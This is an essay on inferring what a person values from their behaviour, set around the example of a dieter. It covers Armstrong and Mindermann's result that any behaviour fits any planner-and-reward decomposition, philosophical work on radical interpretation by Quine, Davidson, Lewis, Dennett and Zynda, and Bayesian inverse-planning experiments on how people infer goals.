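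Armstrong replied that physicists only want to predict what happens, including what would happen in situations that never arise, and that this corresponds to learning the person's policy. Given unlimited data and computing power, they would be finished, but someone who wanted to know the person's values would still have to choose a decomposition. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that physicists also want to know what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. They work this out by changing the conditions and keeping the laws, and the theory with the single law "$E$ happens" would imply that posting the codes makes no difference to anything.

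Two other commenters gave what may be the best reply to the analogy. One pointed out that experiments let us change the conditions and see what the laws do. The other noted that a law of physics turns one state of the world into the next, so history contains an enormous number of examples of the same law acting on different inputs. The degenerate laws could still match all of history by brute force, but only by giving up the regularity that makes ordinary laws short. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and we see only one policy, from one reward function that we cannot see, so a sensible planner has no comparable advantage in simplicity over a silly one.

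Kokotajlo objected that if simplicity cannot choose between $(p, R)$ and its negation $(-p, -R)$, it also cannot choose between an ordinary theory and one with a pointless double inversion built in, and would then be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that simplicity plainly works elsewhere, so the case of values must be special. Kokotajlo is right that a double inversion usually adds bits, but we saw that for a planner and its rewards it can add none. Physics also has inversions that add no bits. If we called electrons positive and protons negative, and adjusted the equations to match, every prediction would be the same. Physicists treat the two versions as one theory with different labels, so the choice has no practical effect. With values, the choice matters because a helper will act on the reward function, and if it picks the wrong version it will do its best to make the dieter miserable.

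At the end of the discussion, Kokotajlo said that the compressed-file analogy assumes what it is meant to prove, because if his hypothesis is true, the intended pair compresses to about the same size as the policy. Armstrong conceded that a simple way of computing the biases from the policy might exist. He thought that anyone who believes in one should support the claim, and that the fact that nobody has found one, though it would have to be simple, is evidence against it. Kokotajlo had already said that he saw no reason in the paper to doubt that one exists. They agreed that the first step is sound but disagreed about who has to argue for the second.

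Armstrong's evidence from failure is fairly weak. Nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour, or even has a complete human policy to start from, so we could easily have missed a short route from one to the other. A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have nothing to do with planners and rewards. One commenter said it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Kokotajlo expected a mature science of the brain to describe many components, and thought people would then have to argue about which of them count as values and which as obstacles. He suspected that simplicity is insufficient, but denied that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it.

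Even so, simplicity helps when we explain what people do. Kokotajlo's example is someone who says he cares about the poor but donates little, conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that he does care and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could suppose that he wants other people to think he cares. The second explanation is much shorter, and many of us would believe it for that reason. But both explanations treat him as a roughly sensible person. We have already left out the explanations on which he wants nothing or hates everything he does.

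The commenter who doubted that people have a reward function in their heads also worried that if a great many decompositions are about as simple as the correct one, the correct one is unlikely to come first. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not equal complexity, and that a search for the simplest theory will find the correct one before it finds a version with a twist added. That is right if the observer picks the single simplest decomposition. But an observer who weighs all of them by the prior has to add up the twisted versions, and 1,024 decompositions that are each ten bits longer have as much total probability as the correct one. If most of the twists change the reward function in trivial ways, adding them up changes little about what a helper should do.

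### Other ways to weigh the explanations

Several people have suggested other priors because a prior on program length alone has trouble with the degenerate pairs. One idea is to count running time. Kokotajlo thought this more suitable for a finite mind, partly because a very short program can take an extremely long time to run. For example, a short program might simulate a simple universe until creatures evolve in it, simulate our world and write the dieter's policy across their own sky, and then read the policy off that sky.

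Running time also seems to count against the greedy planner. To choose an action, this planner checks the reward for each one, and since the reward is 1 for whatever she does, each check means working out what she does. With 1,000 possible actions, the program works out her behaviour 1,000 times. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that would penalise this:

$$Kt = \text{length} + \log(\text{running time}), \qquad KT = \text{length} + \text{running time}.$$

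With the logarithm to base 2, repeating the work 1,000 times adds about ten bits to $Kt$, so the odds against the greedy pair are again about 1,000 to 1. The repetition adds far more to $KT$.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs survive both measures. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it only has to compute the dieter's behaviour once, which any compatible pair must also do. For the other two, they suppose that the planner receives the reward function's source code and not just its output. The greedy planner checks whether the code has the form "1 if the action is what this policy does, 0 otherwise", and if so, it runs the policy once and copies the result. It still behaves exactly like a greedy planner for every reward function, but it is now almost as fast as the policy itself. This trick looks contrived and needs the extra assumption about source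 code, but the indifferent planner doesn't need it, and one degenerate pair is enough to cause the problem. As before, the result shows that the indifferent pair is close to the best compatible pair but not that it beats the intended one, and Kokotajlo objected here too that the intended pair might be the best program once running time counts.

Another suggestion is to limit the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. Limiting the reward function does not rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere, the simplest possible. Limiting the planner does not rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are a line or two of code.

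We could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out all three degenerate pairs, since each puts everything about the person into one component and almost nothing into the other. But it is easy to build a pair that passes. Suppose we divide the dieter's states into parties and everything else. At parties, her planner ignores its reward function and returns what she does. Everywhere else, the planner is greedy and the reward function gives her a point for whatever she does. About half of her behaviour is then in the planner and half in the reward function, but the pair describes her no better than the degenerate pairs did. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect the intended pair to be simpler. They add that most such proposals they have heard come from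 a wish to escape the theorem, not from a theory of how planners and rewards are related.

Armstrong thought that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would then take their place. He thought an observer who added enough information to exclude those too would in effect have written down the intended pair by hand. This is probably too pessimistic as a general claim, because some short assumptions exclude many bad pairs at once. It is an open question whether enough such assumptions exist.

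A reader of one of Armstrong's later posts proposed a prior of this more promising kind. The prior scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across many randomly chosen reward functions, with simpler reward functions counting for more. Planners with higher scores are then exponentially more probable. The reader called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that planners that usually achieve their goals are more likely to exist.

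We can try it on the 64 planners for the dieter who eats at parties and declines at home. She might want cake anywhere, only in company or only in private, and her choices across the two states score a total of 2, 1 or 0 depending on how well they match what she wants. The greedy planner always gets 2 and the anti-greedy planner always gets 0. The indifferent planner, which returns her actual behaviour whatever she wants, gets 2 if she wants cake in company, 1 if she wants it anywhere and 0 if she wants it in private, for an average of 1. If we weight the three reward functions equally and make a planner's probability proportional to $e^{3 \times \text{average score}}$, the greedy planner is about 20 times as probable as the indifferent one and about 400 times as probable as the anti-greedy one.

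This observer learns something from her behaviour, unlike the one who considered all 64 planners equally likely. Adding up the weights of the planners that produce the observed behaviour gives $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ for the hypotheses that she wants cake only in company, anywhere and only in private, which correspond to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the same weights. In this example, then, the evolutionary prior is equivalent to assuming that she usually chooses what is better for her. It also has the same weakness, because an observer who uses it cannot conclude that she makes the same mistake at every party.

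The evolutionary prior also ranks the planner with perfect foresight first, whatever reward function it is paired with. This causes no problem if the observer considers only the three simple wants. If the observer allows any reward function, the one that gives her a point for whatever she does becomes a candidate again, and the observer has to penalise complicated wants as well as incompetent planners. The ratio of the two penalties then determines whether a strange action counts as a strange taste or a mistake, and her behaviour does not help the observer choose that ratio.

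## Is there a fact about what a person believes and wants beyond how they behave?

An observer who sees the dieter eat cake at every party has to call it either a strange taste or a repeated mistake. Many philosophers have doubted that one of these descriptions must be the right one. Some think a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to her, so if two interpretations are equally good, no further fact decides between them. Others think she has real wants inside her and that her behaviour is only evidence of them. The argument began with language, where an interpreter faces a similar puzzle about what people mean.

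### Working out what someone means

W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist translating a language without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. To decide between them, the linguist might point at the animal's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she must first have translated the local phrase for "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. An odd translation of one phrase can compensate for an odd translation of another, much as an odd planner can compensate for an odd reward function.

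Quine assumed that his linguist knew how the speakers would respond in any situation, just as Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that their observer knew the whole policy. He still thought that conflicting translations could fit all this evidence, and he concluded that there is no fact about which of them is correct. He compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that run differently inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine therefore thought that we should abandon our traditional understanding of meaning and reference.

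Donald Davidson, a former student of Quine's, brought in the speaker's beliefs. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he asked how someone could understand a speaker without knowing in advance what his words mean or what he believes. In one of his examples, a man watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Either the man has misjudged the boat, or he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. His remark depends on both what he believes and what he means by "yawl", so we can work out one only by assuming something about the other.

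Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter first assumes that the speaker is mostly right, works out what his words would then mean, and later attributes mistakes to him where that makes better sense of the whole. Davidson wanted the speaker to come out as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpretation required this. If we supposed that the speaker thought yawls grew on trees, had feathers and sang in the morning, we would no longer have a reason to say his thoughts were about yawls.

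Davidson saw a similar problem in decision theory. Whether the dieter accepts a bet on rain depends both on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she wants the prize. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two. Suppose she likes cake better than fruit, but doesn't mind whether she gets cake on heads and fruit on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. On a scale where fruit is worth 0 and cake is worth 1, a biscuit she likes exactly as much as this coin toss is worth 0.5, and a tart she likes exactly as much as a toss between cake and a biscuit is worth 0.75. If she also likes the tart exactly as much as an offer of cake if it rains tomorrow and fruit if it does not, she thinks rain is 75 per cent likely.

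Ramsey's method infers a person's beliefs and wants from her choices alone, but only because it assumes that she weights each prize by how likely she thinks it is and prefers the option with the highest total. This assumption plays the same role as the principle of charity in interpreting language. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it fixes most of the planner before the observer infers anything.

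### Lewis's question about Karl

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) poses the problem in its most general form. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what every particle in him does, and what he would do if things were different, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and how far they do. He imagined an interpreter with unlimited knowledge and patience to make the question vivid, not to propose a practical method.

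His answer was that our ordinary understanding of people supplies six constraints, and that Karl's beliefs and desires are those that fit the constraints best. The *principle of charity* requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, given the life he has had. The *rationalization principle* requires his beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The other four connect his beliefs and desires to language. Karl should mostly try to use sentences truthfully, so that he does not want to say "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present. A finite and reasonably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His speech should normally reveal his beliefs. And his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

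Charity as Lewis stated it does not require Karl to agree with us about everything. It requires that some method $I$ of learning from evidence, and some set $W$ of basic values, would approximately produce both our attitudes and Karl's:

$$I(\text{our evidence}) \approx \text{our beliefs}, \qquad I(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs},$$

$$W(\text{our beliefs}) \approx \text{our desires}, \qquad W(\text{Karl's beliefs}) \approx \text{Karl's desires}.$$

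If someone has lied to Karl all his life, we should expect him to believe the lies, as we would have in his place. The match between him and us is only approximate because upbringing can also change a person's values. For instance, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

Applied to the dieter, these constraints exclude the degenerate pairs. The anti-greedy planner always picks the worst action, so it breaks the rationalization principle. The greedy planner satisfies that principle, since a woman who wants to do exactly what she does has a good reason for everything she does, but charity excludes it. If $W$ gave each person a desire to do whatever that person does, it would give us such desires too, and we don't have them. For the indifferent planner, every reward is zero, so all actions are tied. Lewis requires only that Karl's action be the best available or tied for best, so this pair satisfies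 his formula, even though a woman who wants nothing has no good reason for anything she does. Charity excludes this pair too, because nearly all of us want something.

The theorem that any behaviour fits any values does not refute Lewis, because it allows any function as a planner and so drops all his constraints on interpretation. He thought these constraints come from the common-sense platitudes that together define "belief" and "desire". On this view, someone who claims that the dieter hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option is no longer talking about what the rest of us call wants, even though the claim fits the evidence.

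But charity relies on the interpreter's own opinions about what Karl should believe and want. Lewis raised this objection himself and replied by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to the question of which opinion to use, but it does not show that interpreters with different values will agree. A host who thinks that most people should care more about pleasure than about their weight will interpret the dieter differently from one who thinks the reverse.

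Her case may also have no perfect interpretation. If she wants the cake more than the diet, she satisfies the rationalization principle every time she eats it. But if she also throws out the sugar in her kitchen, asks her friends not to offer her dessert and cries on the way home, then treating the cake as a lapse gives her far more understandable wants, although it means she acts against them. Lewis accepted that where no interpretation meets every constraint, different compromises may be equally good, and he mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. He denied only that two interpretations could both fit perfectly. He wrote that anyone who proved that all the known constraints allowed this would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

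This makes more sense, and looks less like a refusal to lose the argument, if the constraints define what a belief or desire is. A proof that they allow absurd interpretations would then show that the definition was incomplete. But this doesn't much help an observer who wants to know whether the dieter is making a mistake. He allowed that there may be no answer when what people do conflicts with what it would make sense for them to want.

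### Perverse desires and matching beliefs

Nine years later, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis considered a case of the kind he had resisted. He pointed out that we can scramble someone's desires and then scramble her beliefs to match, so that together they rationalise her behaviour just as well as the originals. For example, suppose the dieter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake is moist, which is worth 2 to her, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dry, which is worth −1. Eating it is worth $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 1 = 1.7$, and she eats. Now suppose she does not care about cake. She wants a volcano in Iceland to erupt, which is worth 2 to her, and does not want it to stay quiet, which is worth −1. She also believes that if she eats the cake, the volcano is 90 per cent likely to erupt, so eating is again worth 1.7.

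She is perfectly rational on both accounts. Excluding irrational planners therefore does not solve the problem if we don't already know what the person believes. (A planner has to include her beliefs, since what she does about a want depends on what she thinks will satisfy it.)

Charity counts against interpreting her as believing that cake sets off volcanoes, since nothing in her life could have taught her that, but only if she learns from experience roughly as we do. A sufficiently peculiar way of learning could lead from any experience to any belief. Lewis therefore held that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that an interpretation should favour beliefs and desires about natural ones. Being green is a natural property, unlike being "grue", which philosophers define as green if someone examines it before a certain date and blue otherwise. Likewise, we should interpret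 a person as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If she was born on a Tuesday, she would act the same way on either desire, so her behaviour cannot show which one she has.

Naturalness resembles the simplicity prior, but on Lewis's view it does not depend on a choice of programming language, because the world itself makes some properties more natural than others. Many philosophers doubt that it does. Even if it does, naturalness rules out only contrived desires. Pain is as natural a property as pleasure, so naturalness gives no reason to think the dieter seeks pleasure rather than pain.

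### What other people's minds have to do with hers

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl alone. If Karl is human, the best interpretation of him is the one that works best for humans in general, including humans as they might have been, even if it fits Karl himself rather badly. Lewis compared this case with that of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain electrical state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A calculator with a factory defect may be in that state but not go on to do what the others do. We still say that it has the number in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of its type.

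Suppose that in most people, a certain brain state leads them to refuse cake when they are on a diet. The dieter is often in this state, but it never leads her to refuse. Lewis's revised account, unlike Boltzmann rationality, allows us to say that she wants to keep to her diet and fails at every party. But this requires knowing about her brain and about other people, and what she wants then depends partly on other people. Lewis accepted this drawback because he thought exceptions like hers must be rare. If the state hardly ever led anyone to refuse cake, it would not be a desire to keep to a diet. This way of identifying mistakes is therefore less useful for biases that almost everyone shares, such as anchoring.

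David Lewis thought that if several interpretations of a person are tied for best, the person's attitudes are indeterminate where the interpretations disagree. We can then cautiously attribute only the attitudes that all of them agree on or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns. The cautious option seems useful to someone hosting a dieter who eats cake and is unhappy the next day. Both interpretations of her behaviour imply that she enjoys cake and dislikes something about the next day, so they agree that she would welcome a dessert she likes as much that does not break her diet.

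### Patterns and noise

Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If someone throws a brick at you, anyone who assumes that you see it and don't want it to hit you can predict that you will duck. Predicting this from the light entering your eyes and the signals along your nerves would be hopeless. The intentional stance works extremely well, and the question is what its success implies about whether beliefs and desires are real.

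Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered in terms of compression. He took rows of dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, and added random errors. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 dots takes 900 bits. If describing the picture as alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, with a list of exceptions, takes fewer than 900 bits, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

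We can treat a person's behaviour in the same way. Suppose the dieter eats cake at 90 parties out of 100. Recording each party separately takes 100 bits. Assuming that she always eats and listing the ten exceptions takes about 44 bits, because there are roughly $2^{44}$ ways to choose 10 parties out of 100. Suppose a second observer notices that she declined seven times because she had been to the gym that day. Listing the other three exceptions takes only about 17 bits, but if stating the rule about the gym takes 27 bits, the two descriptions are equally long. The first observer regards the seven refusals as noise, while the second regards them as evidence about her.

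Dennett thought that two rival interpretations of a person can both describe real patterns in her behaviour, with no deeper fact to decide between them, so that the choice is up to the observer. In his example, Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman named Ella, and both predict what she does well enough to make money betting on it. They mostly agree, but when their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that would help either of them improve. One may predict that she will order steak, the other lobster. Occasionally they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. Even then, Dennett argued, one correct prediction by Brown need not show that Brown's interpretation is closer to the truth, because Jones will have done better on other occasions.

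Davidson had drawn a milder conclusion from Quine. He compared rival interpretations with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Having two scales does not make temperature unreal, and there is no further fact about whether water really freezes at 32 or at 0. Dennett replied that interpretations that lead to different predictions cannot be two ways of expressing the same facts. He seems right about Brown and Jones. It is harder to say which differences matter when two interpretations make all the same predictions, as compatible pairs do.

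In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different computations. On both interpretations the machine sometimes makes errors, but the two people disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thought there was no answer to which computation the machine is really carrying out. If we replace the machine with the dieter and computations with values, this is almost exactly Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

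In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong wrote that treating someone as a planner with a reward function is "basically an intentional stance", and that the decomposition is not a natural fact about the world. On his view, we choose to treat people this way, either to predict them, as Dennett does, or to find out what they want so we can give it to them, as Armstrong hoped to do. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree but not certain, and he did not think his objection depended on it.

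We can test predictions of a person's behaviour, but we have no test of whether we helped her that is independent of how we interpret her. Someone who bets on Ella's behaviour using astrology will lose money, while someone who uses a good account of her beliefs and desires will not. But if the host leaves the cake in the kitchen, he helped the dieter on the lapse reading and harmed her on the preference reading, and her behaviour afterwards will fit both.

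Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter version of Dennett's criterion, on which a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. This excludes interpretations that match each movement with a belief or desire by brute force, and it gives a stronger reason to regard patterns as real than Dennett's version did. On its own, however, the criterion does not help determine what a person values, because a program that takes whatever the dieter does and outputs that she wanted to do it is about as short as a program can be.

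### When two descriptions are the same description

Decision theory lets us ask more clearly when rival accounts of a person really differ, because we can write out both accounts in full. Ramsey's method and its successors lead to *representation theorems*, by which, if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities for which she always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Many philosophers took this to show what degrees of belief are, or at least that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

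Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), objected that the probabilities are unique only because the theorem assumes a particular rule for combining them with values. Take any probability $p(E)$ for an event $E$, and replace it with

$$b(E) = 9\,p(E) + 1.$$

Her degrees of belief now run from 1 to 10 and do not obey the laws of probability. The dieter who thought rain 75 per cent likely has a belief of 7.75 in rain and 3.25 in no rain, which add up to 11, although her belief that one or the other will happen is only 10. To find the value of an option, multiply the value $u$ of each outcome by her belief in it, subtract $u$ once, and add up the results:

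$$V = \sum_E \big(b(E)\,u(E) - u(E)\big).$$

The offer of cake if it rains and fruit if it does not is now worth $(7.75 \times 1 - 1) + 0 = 6.75$. A tart for certain is worth $10 \times 0.75 - 0.75 = 6.75$, so she still has no preference between the two. The subtraction removes the extra 1, so every option is worth 9 times as much as before and keeps its place in her ranking. No choice she could make would show whether she has probabilities and the usual rule or these beliefs and the unusual one.

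A recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, adds other examples. One replaces $p$ with $10^{p}$, raises each belief to the power of the outcome's value, and multiplies the results instead of adding them. Another gives the person a different attitude to risk. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for no rain, and her beliefs are the squares of these, 0.5625 and 0.0625. She takes the square root of each belief before using it to weigh a prize, so she makes the same choices.

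| Description of the dieter | Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Value of cake if it rains, fruit if not | Value of a biscuit for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Zynda's scale | 7.75 | 3.25 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
| Powers of ten | 5.62 | 1.78 | 5.62 | 3.16 |
| Doubtful but bold | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Zynda thought that someone who wanted to call degrees of belief real could say that only what these descriptions have in common is real. In all of them she is more confident of rain than of no rain, but they differ on how much more. He concluded that beliefs have an order but not much else, and that probabilities are mainly a tool for interpreting a person's preferences.

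The draft rejects that conclusion by comparing belief with length. We usually add lengths, so rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make 5. But we could measure each length $m$ by $10^m$ and multiply, so the rods would measure 100 and 1,000, and together 100,000. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics to match, but the rods would be as long as before. So two descriptions of a person are equivalent if we can use a single formula to translate the numbers in one into the numbers in the other, one by one, and adjust the rule to give the same choices for every combination of beliefs and wants. Zynda's scale and the powers of ten pass this test, so they are new units for the same beliefs. The description of the bold doubter fails, at least on the usual understanding of risk attitudes, because it includes a separate trait that ordinary expected value leaves out. An account on which the value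 of a prize depends on the weather also fails.

The test makes sense of the disagreement between Davidson and Dennett, because some rivals are like Fahrenheit and Celsius and others aren't. It also separates the compatible pairs. In the negated pair, every reward changes sign and the planner picks the lowest total. We can translate any reward function into its negation with $x \to -x$ and recover it the same way, so the pair passes the test. Statisticians often describe a good decision as the one that minimises loss, and this doesn't mean they want the opposite of what other people want. On this understanding, the negated pair contains the same information as the original, written in units where lower numbers mean more wanted. A helper that acts on the wrong version makes a mistake like reading Celsius as Fahrenheit. The claim that she hates cake is a real rival only if something other than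 cake's role in her choices, such as how the cake feels to her, could make the claim true.

The indifferent pair fails the test because it assigns zero to everything, so her original wants can't be recovered from it. The greedy pair also fails, because it keeps only what she does and discards how much she wanted it. The lapse reading and the preference reading are not translations of each other either. On the lapse reading, she counts the next day's −3 at half, so at the party she chooses like someone who gives the future full weight and values the next day at only −1.5. To get from one reading to the other, we would have to halve later rewards and leave immediate ones alone. That is not a change of units, because the same amount of reward would get different numbers depending on when it arrived. The disagreement about whether the dieter makes a mistake is therefore real, unlike the one about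 whether she secretly hates everything she does.

### What each view makes of the planner-reward result

On the view of Quine and, in some cases, Dennett, when several pairs of values and rationality fit a person's behaviour equally well, nothing makes one of them the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is then what we should expect, and an observer who cannot choose between the pairs has not missed anything. This may be easier to accept about translating a word for rabbits than about what a person wants. When the dieter regrets the cake the next morning, it seems to her that she is right or wrong about something. A defender of the view can answer that her regret is more behaviour to interpret, but her host still has to decide whether to serve cake next week. If he is free to choose between interpretations of her behaviour, he can hardly justify his choice to her by saying that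 he found out what she wanted.

On Lewis's view, the theorem leaves out the constraints that make something a want. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), by J. Robert G. Williams, makes these constraints more demanding. It argues that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her dispositions to act most reasonable, given her experience. Her beliefs should be consistent and supported by her evidence, and her actions should serve desires that it makes sense for her to have. The woman with the volcano clearly fails this test.

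I think Williams's account gets the crude cases right. But his standard of reasonableness is itself a claim about how people should think and what they should care about, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour cannot supply. For Williams, the standard is part of what makes it true that the dieter wants anything, while for Armstrong it is something we bring to her case for our own purposes. If there are facts about what it is reasonable to want, Williams can say that one reading of her is correct. Someone who doubts that there are such facts will think that the standard is as indeterminate as her wants were.

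The remaining view is that wants are inner states that cause behaviour, and behaviour is evidence of them. Dennett attributes a strong form of this view to Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs are something like sentences written in the brain, and that ordinary behaviour results from these states plus interference. On this view, the dieter may have a clear desire to keep to her diet and something else that interferes with it. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it neither supports nor rules out this possibility. Whether examining her brain would reveal the desire is a separate question.

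Meacham and Weisberg support the same view from decision theory. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), they argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are, and that decision theory needs a firmer foundation. If they are right, a description can reproduce someone's choices without describing their mind. The draft on representations also treats beliefs and wants as real psychological quantities that exist before our choices and help to cause them.

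But a realist still has to say which inner state is a desire for cake. The draft suggests that beliefs are probably patterns of connection between brain cells, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. A desire would presumably have to be identified the same way, by what it normally leads people to do. That requires an account of what people normally do when they want something, how far they depart from this, and which departures count as interference. Lewis's constraints were an attempt to write this account down. A realist who accepts such an account can say that the dieter has one set of wants and not another.

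## How do people work out each other's goals?

If we can only recognise a desire by knowing what people normally do when they want something, most of us seem to have that knowledge already. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. We immediately think of explanations: she changed her mind about where she was going, she had an errand to finish first, or she is just behaving erratically.

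We have seen only a few seconds of this woman's behaviour, and the theorem shows that even all of it would fit any values. So when we infer her goal, we must be relying on assumptions about how people act. Psychologists have tried to write these assumptions down precisely enough to predict what an observer will conclude.

### Running a plan backwards

The usual name for this approach is *Bayesian theory of mind*. The observer has a model of how people plan and a list of goals that the person might have, with a probability for each. Fuller versions add a list of things she might believe. The observer works out how likely each goal would make the actions they have just seen, then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each goal:

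$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{surroundings}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{surroundings}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{surroundings}).$$

The first factor on the right comes from the planner the observer assumes, and the second is what the observer believed about her goal before she moved. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call this method *inverse planning*. Their planner uses the Boltzmann formula with a small penalty for every step, so the people it models usually, but not always, take short routes to their goals.

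Suppose the dieter is standing halfway between a cake, five steps to her left, and a bowl of fruit, five steps to her right. Each step costs her 1. If she wants the cake, going left will cost her 5 in total, while a step to the right will bring the total to 7, because she has to come back. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she steps left is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-7}} \approx 0.88$$

if she wants the cake, and 0.12 if she wants the fruit. An observer who started at even odds is now 88 per cent confident that she wants the cake, and will be 98 per cent confident after a second step. Someone who knows about her diet might have started with only a 20 per cent chance of cake. That observer reaches 65 per cent after one step and 93 per cent after two, so even quite different expectations converge quickly.

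The two observers converge because they assume the same planner. A third observer who reversed the probabilities, assuming that she tends to take the longest way to whatever she wants, would be 88 per cent confident after one step that she is going for the fruit.

### Circles in a maze

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people from MIT short animations of a circle moving through a maze with three places labelled A, B and C. They told the participants that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species, each heading for one of these places. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the destination.

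People's ratings depended on routes that the circle could have taken but didn't. In some mazes a solid wall blocked the direct way to B, so a circle heading to either A or B had to go around it, and people thought A and B about equally likely. In other mazes the wall had a gap. When the circle made the same movements around that wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a circle heading to B would have gone through the gap.

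The experimenters compared the ratings with three inverse planning models, which differed in the goals they allowed, and with a simple rule that the circle's goal is whatever it last moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched a circle travel to its goal several times and predicted its route from a new starting place. A correlation of 1 means a model's numbers rise and fall exactly in line with people's average ratings, and 0 means they are unrelated.

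| What the observer assumes about the goal | Judging during the walk | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A place that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A place, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because in most of the animations the circle's latest move is a good guide to where it is going. The rule fails in cases like the wall with a gap, where the earlier part of the path matters. No single model does best throughout. People seem to consider different kinds of goal in different tasks, and the theory does not predict which.

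The first experiment also shows observers trading off strange goals against mistakes. If the model allows the circle only one fixed goal, it has to treat every detour as an error, and it fits people's ratings best when the circle is very error-prone ($\beta = 0.5$). If the model lets the circle change its goal or stop on the way, it fits best when the circle is much more reliable ($\beta = 2$ or 2.5). The circle's path alone could not have settled which account was right. The researchers chose between them by checking which matched the participants' ratings, and this shows what people assume about the circle.

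The third experiment tested when people treat a detour as deliberate. Someone who occasionally strays from the shortest way home may just be wandering, but if she passes the same corner whether she is coming from work or from the doctor's, she probably has a reason to go there. Participants likewise inferred a stop on the way when the detours were large and the routes from different starting points passed through the same place. They did not infer one when the routes had no such place in common.

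Inferring people's goals from their consistent detours works well for errands but badly for steady mistakes. If a commuter always leaves the shortest route at the same place, we can infer that he has an errand there. By the same reasoning, we would conclude that a dieter who eats cake at every party, whoever the host is, goes to parties for the cake, even if she is failing to keep to a diet she values.

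The instructions told participants that the circle had a goal and which places it might be, so they didn't have to make all the assumptions themselves. Baker and colleagues say their models also assume that effort depends on distance, that the agent usually picks the better option, and that its actions have the results it intends. People may make the same assumptions, but the experiments did not test them separately. In the second experiment, the instructions added that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The best-fitting $\beta$ for the leading model fell from 2 to 0.5, so participants seem to have expected the aliens to be much less reliable. The added sentence may have caused this, though the researchers point out that the task was also harder.

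### Wrong beliefs and hard work

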